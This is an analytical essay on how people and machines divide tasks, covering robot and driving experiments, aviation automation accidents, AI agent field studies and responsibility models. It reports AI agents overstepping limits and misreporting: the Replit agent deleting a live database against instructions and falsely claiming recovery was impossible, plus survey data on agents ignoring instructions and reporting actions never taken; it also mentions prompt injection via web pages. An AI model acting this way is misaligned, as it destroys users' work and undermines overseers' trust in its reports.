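The switching robot followed rules based on its confidence, the harm a mistake would do, the person's likely plan, whether the robot or the person was better at the job, and whether the person would have to change course. For example, it fetched a label if it was confident about which colour the person needed, but asked if it had little confidence. The person could give it an order at any time. If it judged an order to be poor, it could propose an alternative, but it followed the original order unless the person agreed to the change.

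The switching robot had the highest mean score, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people per version. Pairs with the switching or high-autonomy robot accepted significantly more deliveries. This somewhat supports letting a machine act alone on a job it does reliably, such as answering a doorbell.

The robot that always asked had the lowest score, below even the one that did nothing without an order. The gap could be due to chance, but the number of messages suggests that the questions were a real burden. One appeared about every seven seconds. If each took two seconds to read and answer, answering them all would have taken about 30% of the trial. In practice, people ignored almost three quarters of them.

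The interface was part of the problem. Participants moved around with the arrow keys and had to reach for the mouse to reply. The messages appeared without a sound, and people absorbed in their own work missed them. Spoken questions and replies might have worked better.

More fundamentally, people disliked the robot's proposals about their own share of the work. The high-autonomy robot sent messages only to ask the person to do something differently, such as put books on a rack so that it could sort them. People answered 22 of the 140 messages. One person was irritated when the robot asked them to answer the door while they were already walking towards it. Others felt that the robot interrupted their workflow, and wanted it to learn their habits and fit in with them.

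This complicates the idea of a cooperative assistant, because dividing work means deciding what both the person and the machine will do. The people in this game seem to have been happy to settle what the robot should do, but not to let it renegotiate what they were doing. They might be more willing if a mistake could hurt somebody, since they could fix most errors in the game with only a small delay.

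In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, 72 people carried out simulated search and rescue with a virtual robot. The robot stayed silent, communicated transparently, added explanations, or adapted its messages to time pressure and relevance. People generally trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and there was no evidence that this increased their workload. Information that needs no reply probably takes much less attention than a question, so an assistant could give frequent updates while asking few questions.

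### Who does what in a collapsed building

Search and rescue is a natural case for dividing work by competence and resources, because robots can enter places that people can't, while people know what a building was used for and where survivors might be. In *Agent's Cooperation Levels to Enhance Human-Robot Teaming*, Tula, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues (2024) designed four levels of cooperation for a team of one person, two robots and an "intelligent assistant system" that supports their cooperation.

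*Applying a Systematic Approach to Design Human-Robot Cooperation in Dynamic Environments*, by Tula, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues, sets out a grid that designers fill in beforehand. For each party, the grid lists its know-how at every stage from gathering information to acting, and its know-how-to-cooperate, such as the ability to detect interference and reallocate work. In the paper's example, the person studies blueprints to choose where to search while the robots find a way through the rubble and report what their sensors detect. If the building becomes more dangerous, the person can give more of the work to the robots.

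The grid helps identify gaps, such as a robot that can detect an obstacle but has no way to tell the person about it. Tula and colleagues conclude from the example that the team needs an intermediary agent. They leave comparing teams with and without the cooperative model to future experiments, so their work shows how to divide tasks this way but not whether doing so saves time or lives.

### Pointing out a truck by eye

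Honda's researchers tried to make the exchange between driver and car as short as possible. Their car can usually steer, brake and change lanes by itself, but it is worse at predicting what other drivers will do. It predicts that a vehicle will cut in if the situation matches a pattern in its models, such as a fast car closing in on a slow one with a gap in the next lane. A truck nearing the end of a merging lane doesn't match any of these patterns, so the car predicts that it will keep going straight.

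*Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (Wang, Weisswange and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype in which the driver looks at another vehicle and presses a button. An eye tracker measures the direction of the driver's gaze, and the software selects the vehicle closest to that direction. It raises that vehicle's lane-change probability to 100%. The planning software then works out the best manoeuvre in response, such as slowing down or moving over. A screen shows the selected vehicle in red and the car's new path as an arrow.

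This divides the work by what each party does best. The driver supplies a prediction and does not have to check whether the next lane is free. According to Wang and colleagues, a driver's input can't make the car less safe, because the car still does all its usual checks. Their argument is mostly convincing, though a mistaken input could still make the car slow down unnecessarily in front of faster traffic.

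The 2021 paper reports only test drives in a simulator. In one, a van was about to join the motorway. With the driver's input, the car slowed smoothly to let the van in, but without that input the car braked hard once the van had entered the lane.

In a later user study, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Eyes*, had 15 people ride in the simulated car through five kinds of situation, including merging lanes and a drunk driver. Participants selected a vehicle by looking at it and tapping the steering wheel twice. Each completed three sessions, with this function available only in the second.

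With the function, the number of times the car came within two seconds of the vehicle ahead fell from 7.0 to 4.8 per session, and the total time it spent that close fell by a fifth. The researchers class such gaps as close but not dangerous, so this is better evidence of a smoother ride than of fewer crashes. They had also chosen situations in which the car's predictions were likely to fail, so the driver would have less to add on an ordinary stretch of motorway.

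Neither trust nor the participants' rating of the experience changed significantly, and the interviews suggest why. Only about half of the inputs changed what the car did, and 11 of the 15 participants said its response was sometimes unclear. Nine found it annoying or confusing when they selected a vehicle and nothing noticeable happened. Four felt obliged to keep helping, which made them doubt that the car could cope without them.

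When the car did not respond to a warning, the cause was often the way it planned. Its planning left out vehicles more than 100 metres away and relied on the assumption that other drivers would obey the lane markings. In some cases, the driver may have been right and the assumption wrong. Either way, the screen showed the car's prediction and plan, but not why the car had not acted on the driver's warning.

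This exchange falls short of what a cooperative assistant would offer, because the driver can contribute to the decision but the car cannot signal disagreement, and the two never settle which of them is watching the truck. A short reply, perhaps a mark on the screen meaning "seen, too far away to act on yet", would complete the exchange and take little time. Wang and colleagues also suggest letting the driver choose whether the car should act on its own assessment of the marked vehicle or carry out a manoeuvre that the driver proposes. That would be closer to the assistant imagined for the truck at the slip road, but it would take up more of the few seconds available.

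### Does a pair beat its better partner?

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

In the photograph experiment, the AI performed better alone than people did. Combining the two produced worse results than the AI alone when people divided the work, but much better results when the AI divided it. The average loss may therefore reflect how researchers usually arranged the collaboration as well as the abilities of the people and the AI. The systems in the pooled experiments are also far weaker than the AI of late 2026, so the pooled figures are best read as a historical baseline.

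Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human Tool* that people became the bottleneck because they had to plan the work, prompt the AI and check everything it produced. In their system, the AI instead breaks a job into parts and calls on the person much as an AI agent calls on software. It calls on them when they have a relevant ability, hold information the AI lacks, or have to authorize something. A profile of each person, filled in the day before, records their abilities, information and authority.

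The 32 participants each worked for 15 minutes with this system and 15 minutes with an ordinary assistant that used the same AI model, GPT-4o, but left the person in charge. Half planned a trip within a budget and other constraints, and half outlined a story:

| Measure | Person leads | AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plan: accuracy | 73% | 87% |
| Story: score given by an AI model | 59 | 68 |
| Story: share of comparisons won, judged by people | 37% | 61% |
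| Story: mental effort | 88 | 71 |

Mental effort also seemed lower for the travel plan, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants said they spent less time writing prompts and checking, and more time making choices. According to its records, the system asked for help mostly when the person's preference would change the plan, and seldom for routine confirmation. That is probably why it avoided the problems of the office robot, which asked a question every seven seconds.

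With this model and these tasks, pairs did better when the AI ran the work than when the person did. But Tang and colleagues did not compare the pairs with the AI working alone, so their study doesn't show that either arrangement beats the better partner on their own. The profiles also relied on people's assessments of their own abilities, which Fügener and colleagues found unreliable. A person who overrates their knowledge of plot structure would get questions that the AI should have answered itself. Some participants felt "carried along" by the system's guidance, which suggests that a person can be busy answering questions without having much say over the plan.

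*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone. It reinterprets data that Riedl and Weidmann collected from people who answered questions on subjects including physics and moral reasoning, both alone and with an AI. People did better with the AI than alone, even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself. With the AI's help, they corrected wrong answers on 17% to 19% of the easiest questions and 31% to 38% of the hardest.

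The person and the AI together did better than either alone on the questions that the AI got wrong. This is synergy in the sense that Wollstadt and Krüger measure, but it doesn't show whether the pair does better across all questions. Looking only at questions that the AI gets wrong removes its main advantage, and on the others the person may still abandon a correct answer.

Riedl and Rosas also ask where the gain comes from. People differed in how well they worked with the AI, and this skill was distinct from how well they did alone. People who were good at working out what others know and think had more of this skill, and those who scored lowest on that ability got no benefit from the AI. The skill worked in much the same way on easy and hard questions. Results varied less from one exchange to the next than would be expected if the AI had also been adjusting to each person, so Riedl and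 Rosas conclude that only the person was adapting.

The inference is indirect because everyone worked with a single AI partner, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that such data can't isolate what is special to a particular pair. But if they are right, the gain is not evidence for negotiated sharing, because a skilled user could get the same benefit from a passive tool. The finding may mean that there is more to gain if machines adapt too, or equally that training people to question an AI's answers is cheaper than building an AI that negotiates.

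## What accident reports and field studies of AI agents show

People who divide a task badly in an experiment usually lose a few points, whereas accident investigators study cases in which a person and a machine worked against each other and people died. Investigators reconstruct these events almost second by second, so we can look for the moment when an exchange between the person and the machine could have helped. Field studies of AI agents describe each event in less detail but cover much more of ordinary use.

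### Pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 carrying 271 people, was approaching Nagoya in Japan with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, a switch on the thrust levers that starts a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The aircraft crashed 100 seconds later, and 264 people died. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) gives this sequence:

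| Seconds after the go lever | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust rises and the aircraft soon levels off. The captain tells the first officer to disengage go-around mode |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on, with go-around mode still active |
| 13–31 | The stabilizer moves from −5.3° to −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit, while the elevators move nose-down |
| 57 | The captain takes the controls at about 510 feet |
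| 66 | Thrust rises again and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 80 | The stall warning sounds |
| 86 | The aircraft peaks at about 1,730 feet and begins to dive |
| 100 | It hits the ground beside the runway |

An airliner's elevators and stabilizer, both on the tail, raise or lower the nose. Pilots move the elevators with the control column, while the larger stabilizer moves slowly and takes over the steady part of the load. On this flight the two worked against each other because the autopilot, in go-around mode, was set to climb while the crew wanted to land. Pushing on the column did not cancel the autopilot's commands to the stabilizer, so when the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot compensated by moving the stabilizer further nose-up.

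The crew knew part of this. The captain reminded the first officer twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and the first officer had to push against strong resistance in the control column. But the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the pilots had no warning of the growing conflict between the stabilizer and the elevators. Neither pilot understood the override function well enough, partly because the manual described it unclearly. The cockpit recording contains no definite statement that either of them meant to switch the autopilots on.

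Two steps of a negotiation were missing. Nobody confirmed the goal before the autopilots took over, and the autopilot could not treat the first officer's push as an objection. There was probably time for both, since the captain took control 44 seconds after the autopilots came on. The handover back to the crew was also incomplete. The autopilots were on for only about 30 seconds, but the stabilizer stayed near its limit for more than 20 seconds after they were off, so the captain unknowingly took over an aircraft that was badly out of trim.

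An easier way to override the autopilot might have been enough to prevent the accident. Airbus had already designed a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot applied force to the column in go-around mode above 400 feet. It had recommended the modification but not required it, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The accident is therefore at least as strong an argument for an easy override as for negotiation. The commission also listed poor coordination between the two pilots among 12 contributing factors, so better communication with the autopilot might not have saved the flight on its own.

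### A correction that kept coming back

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX. According to AirlineRatings, MCAS lowered the nose when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure that angle. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor was 21 degrees out of alignment, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when there was no need, and 189 people died. In March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

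MCAS was designed to lower the nose when it was too high, but both crews were trying to climb. The pilots could feel the control column shaking to warn of a stall, and they could see conflicting speed and altitude readings and the trim wheels turning beside them. Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause. The Lion Air pilots' manual and training did not mention it.

The pilots could stop MCAS by pressing the trim switch, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. Pulling back on the column, which stops other automatic nose-down trim on a 737, did not stop MCAS. The Lion Air captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times. A system that could renegotiate the division of work with the crew would have treated the second or third correction as a sign of disagreement, and shown them what it was doing and on what evidence.

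Boeing had instead relied on the pilots to work this out quickly. Indonesia's accident investigators told the victims' families that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the same assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Aerospace America reports that the board found multiple alerts can add to pilots' workload, and that in these accidents the alerts did not prompt the crews to start the correct procedure immediately. The crews needed to know which of the many alarms had a common cause, and more information would not necessarily have helped them.

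The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely in Jakarta. But their log left out the continuous stall warning and the checklist they had used. According to the official findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, these omissions made it harder for the maintenance staff and the next crew to respond properly.

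The Ethiopian case is less straightforward because Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by then. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for counteracting it, though without formal training. The crew switched off the electric trim but apparently could not turn the stabilizer back by hand at the speed they were flying. When they restored the power, MCAS lowered the nose again. Pilots who knew about the system therefore still needed a practical way to undo what it had done. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian investigators gave the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause, while the NTSB maintained that the existing procedures would have allowed the crew to recover.

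Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once per event, and limits its commands so that a pilot can always overcome them with the column. These changes reduce the system's authority and make it easier to override, but add little that resembles negotiation with the pilot.

### Machines that save lives without asking

Some machines act without the user's agreement and clearly make people safer. One is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to install in F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment it can still prevent one, then rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out during a hard turn and could not have answered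 a request for agreement.

Electronic stability control does something similar for cars. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels if the car starts to skid, often without the driver noticing. In 2007, the US road safety regulator estimated that it would reduce single-vehicle crashes by 34% for passenger cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles. Few safety devices have such a large effect. The United States has required it on all new light vehicles since the 2012 model year.

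These systems differ from the ones in the accidents in several ways:

| System | Time available | Was the goal in dispute? | Authority | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A300 autopilot in go-around mode | 44 seconds | Yes | Almost the full nose-up range of the stabilizer | Disconnect it, since pushing the column had no effect |
| Original MCAS | Minutes | Yes, because of a false reading | Up to 2.5° of stabilizer movement at a time, as often as the sensor triggered it | Switch off the electric trim |
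| Ground collision avoidance | A second or two | Almost never | One brief recovery manoeuvre | Press a switch on the stick |
| Stability control | A fraction of a second | Rarely | Brakes and engine power | Steer elsewhere, or press a button in many cars |

Lack of time may be the least important difference. A pilot with a minute to spare still wants to avoid a mountain, and would gain little from discussing it. Stability control also continuously takes its goal from the driver's steering, whereas the A300's autopilot was still set to a goal that the crew had abandoned.

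However, a designer could have put MCAS in the same class as these systems. It had a reasonable purpose, each activation was limited, and pilots had a switch to turn it off. But limiting each activation did not limit the total effect when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Designers of machines that act unasked therefore have to check that the machine's goal is still undisputed and its authority still narrow when its sensors are wrong.

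As the nose of Flight 140 rose, a protection against stalling called Alpha Floor automatically increased the thrust. This protection suited an aircraft in normal trim, but the autopilot had left the stabilizer trimmed nose-up, so the extra thrust raised the nose further and left the crew fewer ways to recover.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

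Lemkin had told the agent what it could do, but it still had the technical permission to delete the database, so its practical authority was greater than the authority he had given it. Masad responded by announcing that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Like Boeing's redesign, the separation narrows the system's authority. Such a limit is harder to bypass than an instruction, which an agent can ignore.

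### When people want the machine to ask

An agent can leave its user unhappy even when it follows instructions. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The researchers used invented documents and a test email account. After each task the students rated the agent from 1 to 5:

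| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking them to confirm, and 18 wanted a preview, even though the task was to draft and send a message. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought a person should review the text first. The researchers call it "delegation regret" when users are unhappy about an action that goes beyond what they would have authorized, even if the agent did it well.

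The students seem to have treated their instruction as agreement to the goal but not to the particular text. This is a good argument for checking with the user again just before an irreversible step, when they can finally see what the agent is about to do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

The study doesn't fully separate regret from poor quality, because the email also had the lowest success rating. It also doesn't isolate what made people want control. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and visibility to others mattered more than the stakes, since students trusted the agent with a high-stakes assignment. But the agent only checked that assignment and never submitted it. The email was the only task in which the agent acted on someone outside the conversation, so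 it would take a study with several such tasks to show which of the email's features mattered.

Usage data suggest that people don't want to approve everything an agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the agent work and stepping in.

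The agent also stopped by itself. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The reasons are informative:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
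| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Only 11% of the stops were plain requests for permission. Offering approaches, asking for a password only the user has, and letting the user take over the next step all come closer to dividing a task by resources and preferences. So agents in ordinary use already act partly like cooperative assistants, although the data don't show whether user and agent ever agreed on how to divide a whole task.

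Anthropic studied its own product and used Claude to classify the interactions. The company acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so the data show that the exchanges happen but not how much harm they prevent.

### One agent and a whole team

It is clear whose agreement a machine needs when it works with one person, but much less so when it works for a team. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It joined their chats, read shared documents, scheduled meetings and filed bug reports, often without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, deliberately including both people who liked the agent and people who didn't.

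Many of the problems came from actions that the agent had permission to take. It filled documents with comments about contradictions that were only differences between versions, and developers lost a morning dealing with them. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When colleagues asked how a poster was coming along, it posted a link to the unfinished draft because the file was in the team's folder. As with the Replit agent, technical access did not reliably show what the agent was authorized to do, though nobody had explicitly told this agent not to do these things.

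The agent's proposals could be a burden too. It interrupted lively discussions to suggest meetings that neither person wanted, and they then had to decline. Its replies in group chats caused a worse problem for one participant, who found that colleagues stopped offering help because they assumed somebody was already dealing with the request. Engineers worry about the same control deficit when a car hands control to its driver.

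Agreements with the agent were also hard to make and check, and users can't rely on an agreement if they can't see its terms. One participant complained that nobody had accepted the agent's private messages, although it could send them only to people listed as having agreed to receive them. Another compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. When that participant told it to respond less often, it agreed, but the participant didn't know where it had recorded the change.

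The same readiness to act produced some of the agent's best results. It retrieved a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the team's technical lead approved it. It also found a bug by a route that one participant thought no person would have tried. Several teams managed the risk by treating the agent like a new employee, giving it small jobs inside the team before trusting it with more. Qadri and colleagues recommend designing agents to gain authority gradually in this way, which is sensible, but they did not compare it with full autonomy from the start. Participants also found it hard to judge the agent's competence from its record, because it could be excellent at debugging and still misread ordinary social rules.

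The study is useful for its detail, but it has limitations. Researchers at the company that built the agent ran the study, the developers had designed the agent to be highly proactive, and 17 interviews can't show how often any of these problems occurred.

### What cases cannot show about rates

Accident reports have the same limit in a more severe form. The Lion Air crew who landed safely in Jakarta appear in an official report only because the plane crashed on its next flight. The report on Flight 140 has an appendix on earlier incidents, but nobody has counted all the flights on which a brief conflict between pilot and autopilot was resolved. Cases selected because they ended in failure can show how a conflict leads to disaster, but not how common the conflict is or whether negotiated sharing would make it rarer. The cases of pilots saved by ground collision avoidance were selected because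 the system succeeded. The estimate for stability control is stronger evidence because it compares crash rates for cars with and without the system.

For AI agents, the largest collection of cases comes from Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts about agents from eight communities on Reddit, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts describing a delegation failure, which they define as an agent handling a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures, which they sorted into 23 kinds. The following kinds bear most directly on who may do what:

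| Kind of failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected or approved plan | 11.5% |
| Reporting actions it never took | 10.3% |
| Working outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Lemkin's experience combined several of these. Users complained more than three times as often about an agent that failed to ask as about one that asked too much. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents should ask more, because people may be more willing to post about a deleted file than about an annoying question.

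Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 regular users of agents to test whether the posts reflect people's experience. Each user read short scenarios for five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. The ranking of failures in the posts had essentially no correlation (0.03) with the ranking in the survey. Exposing private information made up a larger share of the failures in the posts than excessive flattery or apology did (2.5% against 1.3%), but only 1 of the 14 people asked about it had experienced it, compared with 13 of 16 for flattery or apology. When people had to recall a failure without a scenario to prompt them, only about half described a specific one.

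Even the survey doesn't give a failure rate, since respondents reported only whether each kind of failure had ever happened. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks would have happened to about 80% of people who had each delegated 1,600 tasks. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, so the individual percentages are rough.

The ratings of seriousness are probably more useful for design. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated bypassing security controls at 4.24 and unnecessary requests for permission at 1.93. This supports Horvitz's assumption that an unwanted action usually does more harm than a question. People also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice, which limits how much a user can help by watching the agent. But people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had only read about it did. They may have learned that it was manageable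 or become complacent.

Some users had already devised their own form of negotiation with the agent. One participant now tells the agent not to write code until the two of them have agreed on the scope, sets limits on time and repetition, and requires approval before the agent expands the task. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software support this by showing users the whole workflow before work starts and letting them step in whenever the terms change. They don't report testing these ideas.

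### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Every kind of negotiation relies on a person who understands what they are agreeing to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents undermine this understanding. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them, and repeated requests for approval lead people to stop reading them. Users who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill they need to judge it, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents.

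Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't report measurements of it. If developers train agents on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. That would make the agent harder to supervise and its users even less careful.

The claim about approval fatigue has some support. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. But a high approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose that 5 of every 100 requests are harmful, and that a careful user and a bored user each approve 93. The careful user might refuse all 5 harmful requests and 2 harmless ones, while the bored user, refusing 7 at random, would stop only 0.35 harmful requests on average.

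Anthropic's data are also mixed. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply stop supervising over time. But some interruptions happen because the agent is slow, and users who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. People therefore oversaw less of the harder work, which fits the argument by Mitchell and colleagues, although Anthropic points out that approving every step of a long task is impractical.

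The evidence for lasting loss of skill is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite signs of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different activity from supervising an agent. They also rely on developers' accounts of their own boredom and on decades of research on automation. This research makes the effect plausible, but no study has measured the same people's ability to catch an agent's errors before and after months of supervising one. The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, while the weaker claim that relying on many approval requests is poor oversight is fairly safe.

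People adapted to search engines, but adapting to agents may be harder, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions in the world while the user tries to keep up. Still, some adaptation is already happening. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced failures were more likely than those who had only imagined them to suggest clearer instructions and more checking.

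Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, and several of their proposals are tools. A user could record a judgement before seeing the agent's, or review a finished batch of related changes instead of approving each one. They would also add rotations, breaks and regular practice without AI, because no interface can cure exhaustion or restore a skill that nobody uses. Such measures take time, and early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance.

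Software can also take over some of the checking. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that Claude Code's auto mode, which screens the agent's actions, is better than constantly asking people to approve them. But he notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He is more worried about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. A careful agreement between user and agent gives little protection if the agent follows instructions hidden in a web page.

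The main risk with a cooperative assistant is that it turns negotiation into a stream of small approvals. It would probably do better to settle the limits of a job once, enforce them through permissions, and return to the user only when the goal changes or a step is irreversible. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing whether users still pay attention at those moments by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the users catch. The same test could compare users who negotiate a division of work with users who approve each action. It would also distinguish careful users from bored ones, which an approval rate cannot do.

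## How responsibility is measured, judged and assigned by law

A bored user who approves every request from an AI agent has a duty to check its work but almost no effect on the result. If the agent deletes a database, the user's employer, the public and a court may disagree about who is to blame. Researchers have measured how much people in this position contribute, and asked others whom they would hold responsible. Some countries have begun to assign responsibility by law, starting with cars.

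### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, the duties assigned to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. Role responsibility is much the same as task responsibility. The ResQu model measures only causal responsibility.

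Let X be the action the person takes and Y the machine's recommendation. The person's share is

share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the action before learning the recommendation, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's share is 0 if the observer can always predict the action from the recommendation, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help predict it.

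Suppose a bank clerk approves half of all loan applications and refuses the other half, so that H(X) is one bit. The clerk follows a program's recommendation 90% of the time, whether it is to approve or refuse. The remaining uncertainty is

H(X | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

and the clerk's share is about 47%. A clerk who follows the program 99% of the time has a share of only about 8%. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank might try to comply by adding a clerk of this second kind, who would contribute very little.

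However, the measure captures how unpredictable a person's actions are once the recommendation is known, whatever the quality of those actions. A person with a small share can therefore still be useful. If the program is wrong in 1% of cases and the clerk overrides it in exactly those cases, the clerk has a share of 8% and prevents every error. Another clerk who overrides a perfect program at random in 10% of cases has a share of 47% and makes the decisions worse. Someone who always does the opposite of what the program recommends has a share of 0.

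It also gives an average over many decisions, while a court usually judges one. An older model scores a person's responsibility for a single event as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make that person's action decisive. If a committee of three decides by majority and votes unanimously, one other member would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each member scores 1/2. If the vote is two to one, each member of the majority scores 1. Douer and Meyer prefer an average because designers have to choose a system before anything goes wrong. But if the clerk whose average share is 8% overrides the program and wrongly refuses a loan, that decision is entirely the clerk's.

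The calculations also assume that the person is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and works in conditions that don't change. They don't take time into account, so in Douer and Meyer's example of a weapon that selects its own targets, the operator's share of responsibility is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator objects. If the operator weren't watching, the difference would matter a great deal, because only the second kind of weapon would fire.

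### What people contribute and what they feel

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who played factory inspectors. In each trial, the height of a rectangle gave a clue to whether an item was defective, and a red or green light showed whether an automatic system had classified the item as defective. The student then accepted or rejected it. Half of the students got a strong clue, which was enough to judge about 87% of the items correctly, and the other half got a weak one, which was enough for about 69%. Every student worked with both a strong system and a weak one, which had the same two levels of accuracy as the clues.

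| Student's clue | System | Share if perfectly rational | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Students with a weak clue and a strong system contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They were worse than the system alone at telling defective items from good ones, so they would have done better to follow the light. Like the people who labelled photographs with GoogLeNet, they overestimated themselves. In a second experiment, 30 other students made the same mistake, and their share was 43%.

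Those 30 students also used a system that was equally good at telling items apart but was set to avoid missing defects, even if that meant flagging many good items. It flagged nearly every defective item and 65% of the good ones. The ideal share rose from 12% to 73%, and the students' actual share rose to 85%. A capable machine can therefore leave its user with most of the decision if its designers weigh errors differently from the user, which is a reason to settle the goal before dividing the work.

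The students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7, and across the six combinations of student and system, their average ratings closely followed the measured shares, with a correlation of 0.94. But these questions were about how much they had relied on the system, not whether they would deserve blame. A separate question asked whether a person aided by this system "remains responsible". In the first experiment, students with a weak clue and a strong system rated their own contribution at 2.5 but their agreement with that statement at 4.3. The questions are worded too differently to compare the ratings directly, but people may well think that someone who contributes little can still be responsible.

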